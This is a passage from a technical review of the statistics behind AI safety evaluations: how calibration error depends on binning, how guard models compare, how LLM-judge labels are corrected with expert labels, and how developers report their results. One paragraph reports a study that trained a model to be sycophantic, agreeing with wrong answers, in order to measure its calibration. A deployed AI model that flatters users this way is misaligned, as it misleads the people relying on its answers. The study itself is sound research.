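The number of sentences needed depends on the comparison. On the full set of 771 sentences, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.429, DeepSeek-8B 0.240 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.234. If all three scores vary about as much as DeepSeek's, 50 sentences would almost always be enough to show that Gemma is the worst calibrated, but even 771 are too few to tell whether DeepSeek or Qwen is better calibrated.

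### Confidences that cluster on a few values

Language models that state their confidence as a number tend to repeat a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 on 42% of questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68%.

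Clustering makes ECE sensitive to where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose a classifier gives 60 labels a confidence of 0.95 and 40 labels a confidence of 0.90, and that 48 of the first group and 39 of the second are correct. If both values fall in the same bin, the average confidence is 0.93, the share correct is 0.87 and the ECE is 0.06. If they fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.12. Some programs put a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the bin below the boundary and others put it in the bin above, so two teams could both use ten equal-width bins and report scores that differ by a factor of two.

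Dai and Wang found smaller but substantial shifts. They write that GPT-5.2's ECE on 1,000 general-knowledge questions changed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their table shows a larger change, from 0.082 to 0.102, or 24%. Replacing the ten equal-width bins with ten equal-mass ones lowered the ECE from 0.082 to 0.051.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, partly because it gives a lower ECE than the usual 0 to 100. The order of the scales stayed the same with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the type of bin, which weakens their conclusion.

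| Model | Bins | ECE, 0–100 scale | ECE, 0–20 scale | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | equal-width | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | equal-mass | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | equal-width | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | equal-mass | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

With equal-mass bins, about 90% of the improvement disappears, and a difference of 0.003 on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. A separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones improved for every model, and is better evidence for the shorter scale.

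When a classifier uses only a few values, researchers can skip the bins and report the accuracy at each common value. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it output 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it output 95.

### Conclusions that survive a change of bins

If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its overall accuracy. Any other set of bins that shows overconfidence throughout gives the same ECE, so the choice of bins matters only when some bins are underconfident. ECE is therefore much less sensitive to binning when the errors are large and in one direction.

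*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven public safety benchmarks into one task, in which a model decides whether to flag a text as harmful. It has about 200 items per benchmark, roughly half of them harmful. Hu calculated ECE for six general-purpose models, all substantially overconfident, once with ten equal-width bins and once with ten equal-mass bins. Each model's two scores differed by at most 0.003, and the order of the models stayed the same.

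Hu pooled the benchmarks before calculating ECE to limit the metric's upward bias on small samples. With ten evenly filled bins and 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 items but only about 0.03 on the pooled 1,400.

Pooling can hide miscalibration, because gaps from different benchmarks can cancel within a bin. OLMo-2-7B had a pooled ECE of 0.127, the lowest of the five models that Hu ranked, and it still ranks first with different bins. But the average of its seven separate benchmark scores is 0.172, slightly worse than Gemma-2-9B's 0.171. For every other model, the pooled and averaged figures are within about 0.005 of each other, so chance error in the small benchmarks can't explain OLMo's difference.

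Hu also checked how stable the ranking was in smaller samples. With 100 items per benchmark, ranking the models by F1 gave the full-data order every time. Ranking them by ECE gave an average rank correlation of 0.944 with the full-data order, as would result if two neighbouring models swapped places in slightly more than half of the samples. Using 150 items barely raised the correlation, probably because Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B have nearly equal ECEs (0.195 and 0.197), so their order is close to random. Llama-3.1-8B reliably ranks last, since its interval of 0.343–0.395 is far above all the others.

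Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, gave seven vision-language models the same safety question in 15 different wordings. They compared the average of the 15 scores with the score from a single wording selected on training data. On two benchmarks with 2,037 and 4,031 items, averaging gave a lower ECE in 12 of the 14 model-benchmark pairs. The count was the same with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins and with 15 equal-mass bins, and the average reduction in ECE stayed between 0.116 and 0.118.

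Binning should have little effect on an improvement of that size measured on thousands of labels. The two exceptions, where averaging made ECE worse by 0.030 and 0.021, also appear to be real, because both 95% intervals exclude zero, though the second barely does.

Other choices had much larger effects than the choice of bins. On the second benchmark, MiniCPM-V-4.5 had an ECE of 0.375 with the selected wording and 0.153 with another. Hu found that swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" could reverse a model's errors. On a benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo missed 80% of harmful items and flagged 3% of benign ones before the swap. After the swap, it missed 2% of harmful items and flagged 73% of benign ones.

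Calibration results also depend on the test data. About 40% of the items in Weng and colleagues' benchmarks are unsafe. When they reweighted the data so that only 5% were, averaging gave a significantly lower ECE in ten cases and a significantly higher ECE in the other four. They also used labels from the first benchmark to choose and recalibrate a single prompt for each model. The resulting ECE averaged 0.042 on new items from that benchmark and 0.133 on the second. A developer therefore needs expert labels on the kind of responses the classifier will judge in use.

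### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to detect harmful content. Hu cites a 2024 audit in which Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and found them overconfident. Safety-Flag compares guards with general-purpose models on the same items. Four guards had average ECEs between 0.076 and 0.178, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Some of the guards had trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, but the guards' average was still 0.13 when those cases were excluded.

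Newer designs may do better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and picks the label that makes the text more probable. Its average ECE was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional guard. This 0.05 gap is not much larger than the 0.037 shift Dai and Wang got for LLaMA-4-Maverick by changing the type of bin. But LLaDA-Guard also ranked better on two measures that don't use bins, the Brier score and log loss, the latter of which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

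Lek and colleagues also report the share of all items that a guard labels wrongly with more than 90% confidence. This measure suits small sets of expert labels because it is an ordinary proportion, so a developer can put a Wilson interval around it.

### Differences no larger than the noise

Small differences in ECE can be uninformative even with a thousand labels. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with wrong answers, to test whether its confidence would become less reliable. On 1,000 exam questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103 (p = 0.38), and the 95% intervals, 0.075–0.126 and 0.082–0.135, mostly overlap. If the two scores varied independently, detecting a difference of 0.006 with 80% power would take roughly 75,000 questions. The actual number is probably lower because both models answered the same questions.

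Sahoo describes the result as consistent in direction but not statistically significant. The direction is also doubtful, because the sycophantic model had a lower ECE than the original model after recalibration (0.042 versus 0.060). Sahoo trained each version only once and calls for more seeds.

Khan and Misri (2026) show in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* how much a new seed can change ECE. They took a small classifier that sorts messages such as support requests, fine-tuned it on different amounts of data, and tested every version on the same 1,065 items. Language models wrote all the items and labels.

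| Training rows | Seeds | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 1 | 6.7% |
| 281 | 1 | 9.6% |
| 564 | 2 | 4.1% |
| 987 | 1 | 5.2% |
| 1,413 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 2,108 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 7.0% |

The results are too noisy to show that 564 rows give the best calibration. One of the two models trained on 564 rows had an ECE of 5.3%, so the other must have had about 2.9%. Changing the seed alone moved the score by 2.4 points, nearly as much as the difference between the averages for 564 and 2,818 rows. Khan and Misri conclude that the differences between sizes are about as large as the spread between seeds. The test also adds chance error, because with 15 evenly filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would score nearly 4% on 1,065 items.

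The training program sets aside a tenth of the rows to adjust the classifier's confidences, with a separate adjustment for each type of question. The smallest training set had 143 rows, which left only 14 for all the adjustments. A different 14 could have produced quite different confidences, and a large test set can measure the resulting calibration error but not reduce it.

Training for more passes had a much larger effect on calibration. When Khan and Misri trained on the same 143 rows for 54 passes instead of 4, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. With 564 rows and 20 passes, ECE rose from 5.3% to 13.1%. Each result comes from one seed, but both increases in ECE are several times the 2.4-point difference between seeds.

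ECE can also stay nearly the same when a classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident. Khan and Misri measured an ECE of 7.0% with clean training labels and 6.4% after replacing 10% of the labels with wrong ones. The models trained on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 points on average, while the model trained with the wrong labels was underconfident by 4.6 points.

### What a low overall ECE can hide

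An overall ECE doesn't distinguish a safety classifier's errors on harmful items from its errors on benign ones, so Hu also calculated ECE separately for each group.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Overall ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
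| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

OLMo has the lowest overall ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items. The figures imply that it was overconfident by about 31 points on harmful items (about 77% average confidence, 46% accuracy) and underconfident by about 6 points on benign ones (about 84% average confidence, 90% accuracy). These errors partly cancel in the overall ECE. Llama looks almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items, but only because it flags nearly everything.

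A low ECE doesn't make a classifier's confidence useful either. Hu calculated that if people reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, OLMo would be wrong on 25% of the rest and Gemma on 8%, although OLMo has the lower ECE. Temperature scaling cut Llama's ECE from 0.368 to 0.118, but the model still flagged 85% of benign items because the scaling changes only its confidences, not its decisions. Weng and colleagues gave every image the same 40.3% probability of being unsafe, the rate in their training data. This constant had an ECE of about 0.02 on the first benchmark, compared with an average of 0.109 for the models' averaged scores, although it can't be used to tell any two images apart.

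A perfectly calibrated classifier can have a high ECE when ECE is computed separately for each true class. The classifier that calls every response in the running example safe with 94% confidence has an overall ECE of zero, but an ECE of 0.94 on the harmful responses and 0.06 on the harmless ones. The 0.94 reflects the classifier's failure to detect harm, not poor calibration.

Researchers can instead group the items by the classifier's label. This grouping shows how far to trust a "safe" label, and the classifier that calls everything safe scores zero. The two groupings can rank the groups in opposite orders. On WinoBias, Sabir and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.067 on sentences that annotators labelled male and 0.895 on those labelled female. When they grouped the sentences by the model's own prediction, the male group had the higher ECE, 0.438 against 0.156. Both results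 are consistent with a model that confidently predicts "he" for almost every sentence.

How reliable each label is also depends on how common harm is. On Safety-Flag's balanced items, about 62% of OLMo's "safe" labels and 82% of its flags are correct. If its error rates stayed the same on a set with 6% harmful responses, as in the running example, 96% of its "safe" labels would be correct but only 23% of its flags. So confidences calibrated on the first set would be badly wrong on the second.

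Any such split leaves fewer labels in each group, which is another reason to pool. Safety-Flag's 200 items per benchmark become about 100 harmful and 100 benign. The developer in the running example has only 12 harmful responses. If the classifier labels 80% of such responses correctly, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points between confidence and accuracy on those 12, even with a single bin. At the same harm rate, experts would have to label about 1,670 responses to find 100 harmful ones, about as many as one Safety-Flag benchmark contains.

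## Tests of combining expert labels with automatic ones

The developer in the running example could not remove the classifier's bias by having it label thousands more responses. Suppose an LLM judge flags 70% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3.3% of harmless ones. If two models have harm rates of 8% and 4%, the judge's labels will on average give rates of 8.7% and 6.0%. High agreement with people does not rule out such errors. In simulations by Arawjo, tests on raw judge labels could find a false difference 37% of the time instead of 5%, even when the judge's agreement with humans was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

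Researchers can instead have experts label a small random sample of the responses, use those labels to measure the judge's errors, and correct the judged harm rate. There are two main ways to do this.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity (Se) is the judge's recall on harmful responses, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the true harm rate is θ, the judge correctly flags θ × Se of all responses and wrongly flags (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). The judged harm rate p is the sum:

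p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate.

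The judged rate comes from N judge labels, the sensitivity from the m_harm responses that experts found harmful, and the specificity from the m_safe responses they found harmless. A small error in p changes the corrected rate by 1/J times as much. For an error in specificity the factor is (1 − θ)/J, and for sensitivity it is θ/J. Squaring these factors and multiplying each by the matching variance gives:

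SE² = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_safe + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m_harm] / J²

For confidence intervals, Lee and colleagues first add imaginary successes and failures to all three counts, much as the Agresti–Coull interval does.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that makes no assumptions about how the judge works. Score each label 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The judge labels N responses, and both the judge and an expert label another m. The estimate is:

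θ = mean(judge, N responses) + mean(expert − judge, m responses)

On average the second term cancels the judge's bias exactly, so the estimate is unbiased. The two sets of responses are separate, so their variances add up:

SE² = Var(judge)/N + Var(expert − judge)/m

Suppose the true harm rate is 10%, experts label 100 responses and the judge labels another 2,000. The judge disagrees with the experts on 6% of responses, half of them missed harms and half false alarms, so it also flags 10% overall. The difference between the labels is 1 for 3% of responses, −1 for another 3% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.06. The squared standard error of the combined estimate is 0.09/2,000 + 0.06/100, or 0.000645, which makes the standard error 2.5 percentage points. The experts' 100 labels alone would give 3.0 points, and reaching 2.5 without the judge would take about 140 expert labels.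 If the judge disagrees on only 2% of responses, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, which would take about 370 expert labels without the judge.

If the experts label a random sample of the same kind of responses, both corrections are cases of one formula:

θ = mean(expert, m responses) + λ × [mean(judge, N responses) − mean(judge, m responses)]

The bracket measures whether the experts' sample happened to contain fewer flagged responses than usual. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence. Prediction-powered inference uses λ = 1, and the Rogan–Gladen correction uses λ = 1/J. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, uses the λ that minimises the variance. That value is the covariance of expert and judge labels divided by (1 + m/N) × Var(judge). For the judge with 6% disagreement, it is 0.63, while 1/J is 1.5. The table gives the results for the worked example.

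| Method | Standard error, 6% disagreement | Worth in expert labels | Standard error, 2% disagreement | Worth in expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 3.0 points | 100 | 3.0 points | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.5 points | 73 | 1.7 points | 300 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 points | 140 | 1.6 points | 370 |
| PPI++ | 2.3 points | 170 | 1.5 points | 400 |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the three methods rank in this order in large samples when the harm label is binary, and that PPI++ achieves the lowest possible variance.

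The gain from PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between expert and judge labels. With m expert labels and T responses in total, PPI++ gives the same precision as m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/T)] expert labels would alone. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and discarding it if ρ² is below 0.2. The two judges in the example have ρ² values of 0.44 and 0.79.

### Results on simulated and real data

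Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. In each simulation, the judge labelled 1,000 answers and people labelled another 200. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies. Intervals based on the raw judge labels almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage at every accuracy tested.

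They then used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. They corrected GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with 10% of the human votes, and repeated this with 100 random splits. For six models, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but were 18–27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found that none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than the human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The required accuracy is higher for rarer harms. With unlimited judge labels and equal sensitivity and specificity, a judge needs about 85% on both if half the responses are harmful, 93% at a harm rate of 10%, and 99% at a harm rate of 1%. PPI++ is less demanding because it falls back on the expert labels when the judge is poor.

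*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) tested the method with only 30 human-labelled queries, estimating what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, which is about the precision that 48 human-labelled queries would give alone. Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 at a twelfth of the cost. Labels for 3,000 queries worked nearly as well as labels for 60,000, because extra judge labels shrink only the first term of the variance formula. In the worked example with 6% disagreement, an unlimited number of judge labels would lower the standard error only from 2.54 to 2.45 points.

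Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias in return for lower variance. They estimate the harm rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate together by maximum likelihood, choosing the three values that make all the observed labels most probable. With few expert labels, the best fit can include implausible error rates for the judge, so they allow only error rates inside 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from those labels.

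They tested this on SafeRLHF, a data set of responses labelled as safe or unsafe, with Llama-3.3-70B judging responses from Alpaca-7B. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, equivalent to having about 10% more expert labels. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. On Jigsaw, a set of toxic online comments, the reductions were up to 9% without grouping and up to 23% with it.

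These gains depend on realistic limits for the judge's error rates. If the limits are fixed and wrong, the estimate stays biased however many labels the researchers collect, while unbiased methods keep improving. The false-alarm rate matters most when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 4%, a one-percentage-point error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the result 24 times as much as the same error in the assumed sensitivity.

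### Why a judge rarely more than doubles the expert labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how much a judge's labels can help under any unbiased correction. If the judge is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model, its labels can at most double the effective number of expert labels, even when judge labels are unlimited.

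In a safety evaluation, a model's score is the share of its responses that are harmless, so the condition holds when the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's harm rate. Suppose both are 10%. In the best case, the judge catches every harmful response and all its errors are false alarms. It then flags 20% of responses, half of them wrongly. Its squared correlation with the expert labels is 0.44, so combining its labels with 100 expert labels gives at most the precision of 180 expert labels alone. If the errors are evenly split between misses and false alarms, the equivalent is at most 125. If all the errors are misses, the judge never flags anything and adds nothing. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time in all three cases, so the agreement rate is a poor guide to how many expert labels a judge can save.

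An automatic judge therefore becomes less useful as models become safer. If it is wrong on 2% of responses, it can increase the effective number of expert labels severalfold when the harm rate is 10%, but it can't double that number when the harm rate is 1%.

The limit applies only to unbiased methods that use a uniform random sample of expert labels and treat the judge as a black box, so it need not hold for the constrained-likelihood method. The limit is also higher when judging is much easier than the task itself, rising to 2/ε if the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model. A specialised safety classifier might be that accurate, but the developer needs expert labels to find out.

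Gains in practice were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the best possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot responses, the best possible gain was always below two. Dorner and colleagues also found that replacing the judge's yes-or-no labels with its confidence helped consistently, but the gain stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies they reviewed, prediction-powered inference rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%.

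### Comparing two models with one judge

When comparing two models with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a developer can safely reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity from model A for model B only if the judge's error rates are the same on both. Reusing them would halve the expert work, but a difference in error rates can create a false gap between the models. Suppose both models have a harm rate of 8%, and the judge's false-alarm rate is 3 points higher for model B, perhaps because B's refusals describe the danger in more detail. The judged rates then differ by 2.8 points. If J is 0.67, the correction increases this to a false gap of 4.1 points, about the size of the gap in the running example.

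*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found far larger errors on real data. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
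| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer worse, yet its interval still looked conclusive. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the very poor judge. But a poor judge alone should make PPI++ rely on the human labels, so a chance difference between the labelled questions and the test questions may also have contributed.

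On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models were not significantly different, and the true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still gave a gap of 8.9 points in Qwen's favour, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ gave a gap of 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true gap. A check for different error rates can therefore reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't establish that a shared correction is safe.

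The developer in the running example has 100 expert labels for each model and can correct the classifier's estimate for each model separately. Suppose the true harm rates are 8% and 4%, and the classifier also labels 2,000 further responses from each model. If the classifier disagrees with the experts on 2% of responses, with balanced errors, PPI++ lowers the standard error of the difference from 3.3 to 2.0 percentage points and raises power from 22% to about 52%. If it disagrees on 6%, power rises only to about 28%.

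### Rare harms and very small expert sets

Sensitivity, or recall, is hard to measure with few harmful responses. If the judge flagged all four of model B's harmful responses, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 51% to 100%.

The opposite problem arises if the judge agrees with the experts on all 100 responses. The differences between their labels then have zero variance, so the formula for prediction-powered inference gives the same interval as if the judge were perfect. If the judge flags 4% of 2,000 further responses, the calculated standard error is 0.4 points and the interval runs from about 3.1% to 4.9%. But a judge that misses harm in 2% of all responses would still agree with the experts on all 100 about 13% of the time. In that case the true harm rate could be 6%, which is outside the interval.

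Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled responses, one missed harm and one false alarm, when agreement is perfect. In this example, that raises the standard error to about 1.5 points, and the interval then includes 6%. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per model and never fewer than 15. These minimums are too low for rare harms. At a harm rate of 4%, 29% of samples of 30 would contain no harmful responses and so give no information about what the judge misses.

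*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, offers the bootstrap as an alternative when the normal approximation is poor. However, bootstrap intervals also performed badly with small samples in several of the simulations described earlier, so switching to them may not solve the problem.

Small samples cause similar problems for intervals around single ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested conformal prediction, which uses human-rated examples to estimate how far a judge's rating may be from a person's. The tests used GPT-4o mini as the judge and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers, with half of each set for calibration. One method's intervals contained the human rating only 69–79% of the time, short of the 90% target. Another method's intervals contained it 95–97% of the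 time, but they averaged 3.0–3.8 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so they ruled out little of the scale.

### When experts and judge see different responses

Teams often have experts label a set with extra harmful responses, so that there are enough to study, and then run the judge on ordinary responses. This makes prediction-powered inference give wrong estimates. Suppose the judge has 70% sensitivity and 96.7% specificity, as in the worked example, and half of the responses the experts label are harmful. The judge's harm rate on that set is 13.3 points too low, mainly because it misses 30% of the harmful responses. On ordinary responses with a true harm rate of 10%, its misses and false alarms cancel out, so its rate is already correct. Adding the 13.3-point correction from the experts' set would raise the estimate to 23.3%.

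The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 10%, because it uses error rates within the harmful and harmless groups, which do not depend on group size. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. When they fixed the accuracy of the judged set at 50% and varied that of the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

That advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. A set built to contain harm may hold mostly blatant cases, which are easier to catch than the borderline ones in ordinary use. Fiedler's biology results show how much a judge's error rates can change when only the model that wrote the answers is different.

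The safer approach is to draw the expert sample at random from the responses that the judge labels. Arawjo adds that when researchers compare models on the same prompts, experts should label every model's response to each sampled prompt. Arawjo also says that researchers need separate data for improving the judge's instructions, because a judge adjusted to fit the experts' labels will appear more accurate on those labels than it is elsewhere.

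### Which responses to send to experts

A random sample can include more of the informative responses for experts to label, as long as the developer knows each response's chance of selection and weights its label by the inverse of that chance. For example, a response with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 responses.

The simplest version divides responses into those the judge flagged and those it passed. The estimate is most precise when each group's number of labels is proportional to its share of responses times the standard deviation of the expert labels within it. The judge with 6% disagreement flags 10% of responses, and 70% of those are harmful, which gives a standard deviation of 0.46 and a product of 0.046. Of the 90% it passes, 3.3% are harmful, which gives a standard deviation of 0.18 and a product of 0.162. The best split of 100 expert labels is therefore 22 flagged responses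 and 78 passed ones. The standard error is then 2.1 points, compared with 2.3 for PPI++ with a simple random sample of 100, and is about the same as 200 randomly sampled expert labels would give without the judge.

If experts labeled only the flagged responses, their labels would show how many flags are false alarms but not how much harm the judge missed, which in this example is three of every ten harmful responses.

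Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing labels between truly harmful and truly harmless responses. For this judge, the rule gives about three harmless responses for each harmful one, compared with nine in a random sample. A developer can follow it when choosing from responses that experts have already labelled, but nobody knows which new responses are harmful until an expert has read them.

If the judge reports a confidence, the developer can vary the sampling rate more finely. A response with a 40% chance of being harmful has a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.10 for one with a 1% chance, so the first should be about five times as likely to go to an expert. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls the general approach active testing. Companies use a related method to estimate how common rule-breaking content is on their platforms, according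 to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), and Meta has released software for it.

The danger is a judge that gives wrong labels with high confidence, as many of the classifiers in the previous section did. If experts almost never see the responses it labels safe, a single harmful one that they do see can distort the estimate. In a set of 2,000 responses, a harmful response that had a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 and raises the estimated harm rate by 2.5 points. The developer can limit this by setting a minimum chance of selection for every response, including those the judge labels safe with the highest confidence.

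## Audits of published evaluations and reporting standards

Readers can use the methods described so far to check a safety claim only if the developer publishes the necessary numbers. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine documents about frontier models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None included the correlation between related prompts or repeated responses, which readers need to judge how much independent evidence a result contains. Kaur does not state how many harm rates the documents contain, so the share of incomplete results is unknown.

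### Four prompts out of 328

An evaluation report can give exact counts and still omit the share of responses that were harmful, which matters most to users. In the Claude 2 example described earlier, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal, but not how many of the 1,640 responses (five per prompt) were harmful.

The published figures allow only a rough range. If Anthropic counted a prompt as soon as one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic noted that one of the prompts disrupted about half of the model's responses, which means two or three out of five. That narrows the range to between 5 and 18 harmful responses, or 0.3–1.1%. If Anthropic instead averaged the five responses before comparing them with the refusal, other prompts could have drawn harmful responses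 that were not counted, and this range would be wrong.

Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would let readers calculate the rate per response and its standard error. If the four prompts had drawn 5, 2, 1 and 1 harmful responses, the rate would be 0.55%. Treating all 1,640 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, but the clustered formula gives 0.34 because the harmful responses are concentrated on a few prompts. The rate per prompt is still useful. If it counts every prompt with at least one harmful response, it estimates how often a user who tries a harmful request five times gets at least one harmful response.

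### Reviews of benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences. They had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of these, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 16% figure has its own labelling error, since a single expert coded most of the articles. Two experts coded 46 articles, and their agreement on the categorical questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether an article contains a statistical test is probably easier to judge than most of the other questions, such as whether a definition is contested. The bigger limitation is that only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the 16% may not apply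 to developers' safety reports.

Error bars would not have fixed every benchmark in the review, because the usual standard error treats the prompts as a random draw from a larger population. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get and another 27.0% did so in part. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so a narrow interval around a benchmark score is weak evidence about ordinary use. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those.

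*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the 16% figure does not mean that all the untested differences are noise. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, gives some idea of how many might be. Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs of nine models using their published scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction for the number of tests, all of them between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Without the correction, each would have been significant, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. A test on individual questions would have been more sensitive, but Chandrahas had only the overall scores. With 100 prompts per model instead of 14,042, the standard errors would be about 12 times as large.

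### Reports on dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, with 28 criteria in six categories. The criteria include reporting the number of test items, the agreement between human graders, the uncertainty of each score and the number of runs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each evaluation independently, and the companies could object before the scores became final.

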